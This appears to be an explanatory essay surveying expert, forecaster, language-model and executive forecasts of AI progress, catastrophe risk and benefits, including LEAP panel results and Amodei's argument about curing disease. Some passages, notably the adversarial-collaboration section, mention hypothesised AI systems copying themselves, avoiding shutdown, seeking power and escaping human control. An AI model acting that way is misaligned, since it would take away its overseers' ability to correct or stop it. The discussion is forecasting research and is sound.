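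Leaders in AI safety and related fields are a different kind of extreme sample. Before a 2026 summit on existential security, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers in February, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. These leaders know the arguments better than almost anyone, but most took up this work because they found the arguments convincing. A critic added that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and had circulated memos by prominent figures before polling them. The organisers replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before then.

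It is harder to tell whom the Cybernews survey of October 2026 represents. It ran online for nine days, and its 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Besides the 39.2% who wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, according to Playtech, for a total of 54.9%. Sandle (2026) correctly wrote that more than half "of those questioned" favoured slowing or stopping, but the headline, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, refers simply to "AI researchers". Even if the sample were random, 54.9% of 103 respondents would be too few to show that most researchers want this.

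### The same question put to language models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question in November 2026. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the AI researchers' 0% to 70%.

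So much agreement would be impressive if the models had reached their answers separately. They didn't. The human writing they learn from may well include the ESPAI question and its published results, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

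independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.9 it is barely more than one.

The models' answers aren't even a good summary of what researchers think. In 88% of them, the most likely cause of such a disaster was loss of control over AI, and in almost none was it malicious use by people. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of researchers named human misuse as the biggest risk of the next ten years, and only 20.4% named AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The questions differ, and misuse could easily be the bigger danger over ten years without being the most likely cause of extinction, but the gap is very wide.

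More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that the better models' estimates reflect some information about their own capabilities. They may equally reflect more of what people have written about AI risk. He suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and checking whether they still give 10%.

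## What forecasting panels expect

Serving on a forecasting panel takes more work than answering a 15-minute survey. The organisers set a resolution rule in advance, which defines what will count as the event happening. They ask members to write out their reasons, question the same people again in later rounds (or waves) to see whether they have changed their minds, and reward accuracy where they can.

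The rule for settling a forecasting question can be stricter than a casual reader would expect. In spring 2026 one panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

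Accurate forecasts about the distant future are harder to reward than those about the next few years. A forecaster can collect a prize in 2028 for a good forecast about 2027, but today's forecasters won't be around in 2101 to collect one for a forecast about 2100. Panels still ask about the distant future, partly in the hope that people who are accurate on near-term questions will also be accurate on long-term ones.

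### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through the four stages of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute. They made forecasts alone and in groups, and the organisers offered cash prizes. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* gives the main results, where a catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

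| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all experts) | about 9% |

The participants disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Both groups answered just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

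The two groups' accuracy so far gives little reason to trust one over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### An argument between 20% and 0.12%

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't, and had them work together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

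The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction or a collapse so deep that, for example, the world's population would stay below a million for the next million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

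The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The two groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

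The concerned group expected AI to far exceed human abilities sooner than the sceptics did, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and had more faith in society's response. Some also doubted that mental ability would be enough without strong physical capabilities.

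The participants searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, meaning questions whose answers would shift their estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Most of the sceptics hadn't been persuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk, but said a real demonstration would persuade them. Years without one would reassure the concerned group.

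Even so, the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Simple arithmetic shows why a single question can rarely do much more. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% says he would go up to 10% if METR found those abilities. His current estimate already allows for that possibility, so

$$0.10 \times P(\text{METR finds them}) \le 0.0012$$

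and he must think there is at most a 1.2% chance of the finding. If he thought it likely, his estimate would already be higher. Someone with a very low estimate can expect to make either small changes or very unlikely ones.

The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about keeping AI systems from becoming misaligned, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would do little to change either group's views, so a boom in AI-driven growth by 2030 would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

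The groups' estimates were much closer over longer periods. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

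The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

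That is a reasonable worry, but superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions, where assuming slow change works well. Whether it works for AI is disputed. Another reader noted that the concerned group began its summary of its own case with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If that is correct, multiplying the probabilities of the required steps, which made *AI 2027*'s race ending look unlikely, makes survival look unlikely instead.

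Many of the sceptics still thought their own numbers worryingly high. A 0.12% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths. Because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, neither 20% nor 0.12% shows what a typical expert or forecaster believes.

### Who sits on LEAP

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in summer 2025 and runs a new wave about once a month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry. Fewer than a quarter of these experts were computer scientists, while nearly all of ESPAI's respondents have published at technical AI venues. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the wave. Most of the members of the public had been especially engaged participants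 in earlier research, so they aren't quite typical, though the organisers reweight their answers to match the US population.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Someone who trusted a single expert completely would therefore still face, on average, about half the total uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply.

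### AGI and the size of AI's effects

In Wave 8, from April and May 2026, LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work.

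The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore slightly wrong. Their overall probability for 2050 is about

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

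or 40%. To reach an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the even-chance date at around 2057. It is only a rough date, because the medians come from separate questions and need not describe any one person's beliefs.

The Forecasting Research Institute also describes AGI in a footnote as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so these dates don't apply to the footnote's definition.

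LEAP's experts expect AGI later than ESPAI's 2024 respondents expected HLMI (2042), even though HLMI also covers physical work and has to cost less than human labour. LEAP requires a product on sale and a panel's agreement, but these requirements shouldn't add fifteen years. Differences in who was asked and how the questions were worded seem a better explanation. The extra information LEAP's experts had by 2026 doesn't explain the gap, since recent progress should have made their dates earlier.

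The superforecasters expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, and the experts expected it in 2030. So superforecasters who give low odds of extinction may still be impressed by the technology.

Wave 8 also used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For AI in 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, a 70% chance in total that AI will be at least as important as electricity. The superforecasters gave nearly identical figures.

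LEAP had asked the same question nine months earlier, so it could see how individuals' answers changed. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

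A high level on the scale can be good or bad, so LEAP asked separately about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. The expert figure is close to the 56% that Pew found in 2024, but Pew's figure for American adults was 17%. The gap between the two public figures may be partly because LEAP's public respondents were more engaged, and partly because the surveys were a year and a half apart.

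Most groups were less optimistic about AI's effects on private life. While 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. A similar share of the public (66.7%) expected relationships to suffer, but only 50.9% of superforecasters did.

### When the panel is its own judge

No official statistic measures whether AGI has arrived, so LEAP has its own members vote on it. This makes the forecasts possible to score, but panellists have to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the technology, and many of the people who vote in 2050 will presumably be new members.

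This caused trouble with a question from LEAP's first wave that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. LEAP's 2025 report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

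*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that LEAP asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote, and an expert could give it while thinking the probability of rapid progress was much lower than 23%, or higher.

Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it anyway if it isn't, because people read the scenarios differently. If $p$ is her probability of rapid progress, the share she should expect is

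$$0.85p + 0.20(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.23$ this comes to 35%. She would answer 23% only if $p$ were below 5%. Another expert might expect a more cautious panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and 5% if it isn't. If he answered 23%, he would be giving rapid progress a 33% chance.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, which makes the average the best answer. For an expert with $p = 0.23$ and the first set of expectations, that is 35%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, which is 20% because she thinks that result is more likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it.

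Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defended asking panel members to predict their peers' answers. He argued that even if a stubborn member will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is useful, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. Karger also said that the criticism didn't much affect the report's five main findings, which titotal accepted. But as titotal replied, a single question can't separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the panel. LEAP could have avoided the problem by asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions it could score.

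The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. A reader's update under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records the change.

Yarrow Bouchard, who spotted the error before titotal did, has another objection that the correction doesn't address. Bouchard thinks even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, partly because in late 2025 forecasters on the site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panellists who see an ambitious scenario labelled "slow" may take it as the minimum that will happen. LEAP used the scenarios again in Waves 9 and 10, so the problem could affect more than one question.

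### The chance of catastrophe

Wave 9, from May and June 2026, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. LEAP asked what panellists would say if progress to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts with no assumption about progress. The medians were:

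| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

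The table also gives a rough idea of how likely the experts think rapid progress is, which the disputed question couldn't. Call the risk $S$ under slow progress, $R$ under rapid progress and $U$ with no assumption. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, then

$$P(\text{rapid}) \le \frac{U - S}{R - S}$$

This gives a maximum of 24% using the figures for 2030, 25% using those for 2050 and 38% using those for 2100. These limits are approximate, because medians from different questions don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities would. They suggest that the typical expert thinks rapid progress is less likely than not, but can't show whether that expert would give it a 5% or a 23% chance.

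XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and LEAP's experts later put it at 5%. The two panels had different members, and LEAP's group includes economists and policy researchers, so the difference is not evidence that experts became less worried after 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared AI with other dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If they are right, the division between AI and other causes is less informative, because a war or an engineered virus involving AI could count as either.

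In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI models too. The median probability that four models gave for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the experts' figures for every date. For 2050 the individual answers ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The institute says an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July, but the benchmark, like a human track record, covers only settled questions. The four models hardly provide four independent opinions, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

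### Smaller disasters and political harms

LEAP's panellists think a smaller disaster is more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, about the toll of a small airliner crash. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

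The experts give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, so their overall probability of it happening by then is about 16%. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a single category of risk by late 2030, even though its threshold for catastrophic harm was mostly higher. But that study also counted kinds of harm that LEAP's question leaves out, such as harm to democracy. The choice of experts may also matter, since the Delphi group were specialists in AI risk assessment, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

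Wave 9 covered political harm separately. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert, making no assumption about AI, expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Panellists who expected more authoritarian governments argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship.

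The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised scam messages to cause much of the increase.

### Health, wealth and happiness

Wave 10, from June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and to 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public expected the pace of AI progress to make less difference. Many panellists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would help much soon, since these diseases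 persist largely because of poverty and poor health systems. Others thought AI might reduce that poverty.

The median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. The 6-year gain under slow progress is less than half the roughly 13 years gained between 1946 and 2023, a period of similar length, so the experts evidently expect improvement to get much harder without rapid AI progress. Even 95 would be modest for a scenario in which machines outperform the best humans at everything from the early 2030s onward.

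The growth forecasts are also modest. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. In *AI 2040*, the negotiated-delay scenario, the economy doubles every year, while the median expert gives only a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies will reach 10%.

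Poorer countries gain less in these forecasts. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects growth of nearly 6% in 2050 under rapid AI progress, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panellists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so workers in poor countries could no longer use it to move into better jobs.

The LEAP panel also forecast how much American chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users who would demand enormous sums raise the average, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

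Panellists expected these changes to have little effect on how people rate their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, and none was above 6.1, whatever happened with AI. The average has hardly moved in over a decade, despite a pandemic and a surge of inflation, and some panellists feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. People who live longer and earn more may also come to expect more, so the score could stay flat even though few of them would want to return to their earlier circumstances.

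All these benefits are median forecasts, and a 10% chance of disaster barely changes a median. The panel can therefore expect Americans to live to 95 under rapid progress and still give that future a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to this risk by 2100, or at least 64 million expected deaths. It would also prevent about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050, or about 58 million in total if the difference lasts until 2100. The two totals are close, but the first doesn't account for the chance that a catastrophe kills far more than a tenth of humanity, and the second covers only those three diseases.

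## What chip makers and AI executives predict

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay written mainly to ask AI companies to slow down. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to still kill half a million people a year in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid.

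The same executive can be precise on one subject and vague on another. Executives' predictions are usually easiest to check when they concern chip sales and hardest when they concern human extinction.

### When AGI will arrive, or whether it has

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told an audience at Stanford in March 2024 that when AGI would arrive depended on what the term meant. If it meant doing well on every test people could set, he guessed that AI would manage it within five years. That gives a deadline of March 2029 and a rough criterion, but he gave no probability and nobody has listed the tests.

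Huang's later statements are looser. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could build a company worth a billion dollars. Huang said AI was already there, but put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. He pointed to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In late August he called the debate about AGI pointless because he cares about whether AI does useful work, according to *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Duprey (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* that about a week later Huang announced on X that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors.

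Nobody can judge whether his claim that "AGI has arrived" is true without knowing which definition he was using. His 2024 forecast is still open, and anyone who wants to check it can write the list of tests.

PCWPlus also reports that OpenAI expects to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would call AGI. The forecast has a deadline, but Altman would be judging his own company's success, and outsiders can't examine a system kept inside the company.

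Other executives have given dates too. Elon Musk of xAI gave his in a post on X and later at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made his prediction on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Altman made two in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*.

| Who and when | Prediction | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025, and than all humans combined by 2029 | Only after agreeing what "smarter" means |
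| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others probably have an AI in 2025 that works as a mid-level engineer | Partly; companies disagree about what a mid-level engineer does |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that reach new insights arrive in 2026 | Partly; "new insight" could mean very little |
| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027 | Hardly; factory robots already do |
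| Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027, and than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | As for 2024 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance by 2030 of an AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Nearly; it has a date and a probability but needs a test |

In less than two years, Musk moved his predicted dates one or two years later. Altman's prediction for 2026 has arguably come true, since OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts that October. Klainerman would probably disagree. He accepts that many of the results are correct but doesn't think proving theorems shows an ability to invent new concepts.

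Klainerman also quotes two statements that cannot be tested. In February 2025 Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and in June Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is the point of no return, so the metaphor implies that AI can now improve itself without people and that nobody can stop it. Fifteen months after Altman wrote this, Amodei described such self-improvement as only "starting to happen", and as something to pursue very carefully, if at all.

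Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for weeks at a time. Its owners could run millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times as fast as a human. Outsiders could check whether a model meets most of these criteria if the company gave them access.

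His dates are harder to check because most are the earliest he thinks powerful AI could arrive, and missing them wouldn't prove him wrong. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he called it likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for another year or two as it has for the past decade. Over those twenty months, his estimates stayed between one and two years away. But in January 2026 he also saw a "very strong chance" of powerful AI in "the next few" years, and if nothing like it exists by the end of 2030, he will have been badly overconfident.

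One of his January predictions was that AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation without human help. Two years would be January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for a model that can do AI research.

Anthropic's own plans have been more cautious than its chief executive's predictions. In January 2026 the company was aiming to break even by the end of 2028, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. A company confident of running millions of genius-level AIs by then would presumably aim to make a profit. But budgeting for the slower outcome is sensible, since Amodei himself says that powerful AI could take considerably longer.

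### How many chips the world will buy

In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that it expected $3 trillion to $4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. Huang spoke of an opportunity over the next five years, which sounded like a total. But in November Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, described the same range as annual spending. As a five-year total, the midpoint of $3.5 trillion averages $700 billion a year, a fifth of what Kress's description implies for 2030.

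At a meeting for analysts in November 2025, Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI processors, predicted that the market for AI computing in data centres would reach $1 trillion by 2030. Her targets for AMD included a share of at least 10% within three to five years. AMD can work to increase its share but has little control over the size of the market. If the market reaches only $500 billion, a 10% share would meet the target but bring in $50 billion in revenue instead of $100 billion.

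At the CES trade show in January 2026, Su said the number of active AI users would grow from about one billion to more than five billion within five years. About six billion people were online in 2025, so most of them would have to use AI for her forecast to come true. Whether it does depends heavily on what counts as use. Someone who reads the AI summary above their search results might count as an active user without having chosen to use AI.

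In December 2025 Micron, an American maker of memory chips, forecast that the market for high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors and feeds them data, would grow from about $35 billion that year to $100 billion in 2028. It had previously expected the market to reach $100 billion in 2030. The new date implies growth of about 42% a year from 2025, compared with about 23% a year for the old one.

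Readers will be able to check these forecasts against company accounts and industry sales figures, which makes them much easier to score than dates for AGI. They are also better informed in the short run, because chip makers see their customers' orders in advance. But those orders don't extend to 2030, so the companies have to guess how useful AI will be by then, and each of them gains if investors and customers believe a high guess. Even an accurate forecast of chip sales wouldn't show that the buyers had spent their money well.

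Huang's broader claims about industry are vaguer. At an Nvidia conference in Berlin in October 2026, he said that every company in Europe would undoubtedly become an AI company, according to *رئيس إنفيديا* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. He gave no date, and the term is loose enough that a business with a chatbot on its website might qualify. In a clip that recirculated the same month, he hoped that new factories would be "highly robotic" within ten years. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Next AI Frontier* notes that the video was already old, so the ten years began before October 2026. After his reinstatement as chief executive on 23 November, Huang told another Nvidia conference that the company aims to "reindustrialise the US", as NDTV Profit's *'Sorry About That': Jensen Huang Apologises At Nvidia GTC* reports. This is an aim rather than a prediction, and he gave no number of factories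 or jobs.

### Amodei's argument about medicine

Amodei argued for his prediction about disease in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He assumes that powerful AI exists and asks what would happen in the following five to ten years.

Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days, because experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is. He also rejects the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. To work out how much it would add, he borrows a method from economics and asks what else each field is short of. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a field that is short of something other than intelligence gains little from more intelligence.

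Biology research is slow because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials in people take years. Good data is also scarce, and the body's chemistry is so complex that the effects of changing one part are hard to predict. Many biologists therefore doubt that AI can do much more than analyse existing data. Amodei replies that they misunderstand the kind of AI he means, which would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments, inventing new methods, and running laboratory robots or directing human assistants.

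He then argues that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He has in mind tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. In his estimate, there is about one such discovery a year, and together they account for more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

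- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money wasn't the main thing missing.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

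Ten times the rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow others. Suppose a treatment takes three rounds of work, each with four years of thinking and organising and one year of experiments, or 15 years in all. If AI made the thinking and organising ten times as fast, the treatment would take 4.2 years. If AI made them a hundred times as fast, it would still take 3.1 years, because the experiments alone take three. Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could make a century of progress in biology in one year. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in five or ten, because AI could work on huge numbers of problems in parallel.

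He thinks even clinical trials could take only about a year per drug if AI produces drugs that work as well as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months because they were so effective. Trials are slow, he says, largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit.

McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarizes the expected results as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also suggested that the human lifespan might double to about 150 years, but warned that his list would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

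The argument has weak points. If the major discoveries account for half of progress, and AI makes only those ten times as frequent, biology as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

which gives roughly 28 to 55 years of progress in five to ten. To get the full century, the other half has to speed up as well. Amodei says that it mostly follows from the big discoveries, but offers little evidence for this. The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew about thousands of oddities in bacteria, and most of them never led to anything. A cleverer researcher might have picked the right one sooner, or might have had to test a great many of them in the laboratory.

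Approval may be a bigger problem than he first allowed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload it without reform. At that pace, a drug would have to enter the process by about spring 2029 to reach patients by September 2036, the end of his latest range. It would have had to enter in 2024 to reach them in 2031, the early end.

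His dates, at least, have not changed. In 2024 he wrote that an aggressive timeline for AI would bring the cures in seven to twelve years, or between 2031 and 2036. In his September 2026 essay he wrote "the next 5–10 years", which covers the same period. But he no longer says that powerful AI has to arrive first. He also says only that AI "could" cure most major diseases, so no outcome would strictly refute him. A fair test might be to take the ten diseases that killed the most people in 2026 and check in 2036 how many of them doctors can reliably cure or prevent.

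Outside medicine he is less confident. He thinks AI could help poor countries catch up, but he expects corruption and distrust of new treatments to slow this down. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. Many summaries of the essay leave out this half.

### Other promised benefits

Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025, he said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. If he meant literally all disease, any illness remaining in 2036 would prove the prediction wrong, but a looser version is close to Amodei's and equally hard to score. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs, so his prediction is partly about products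 he hopes to sell.

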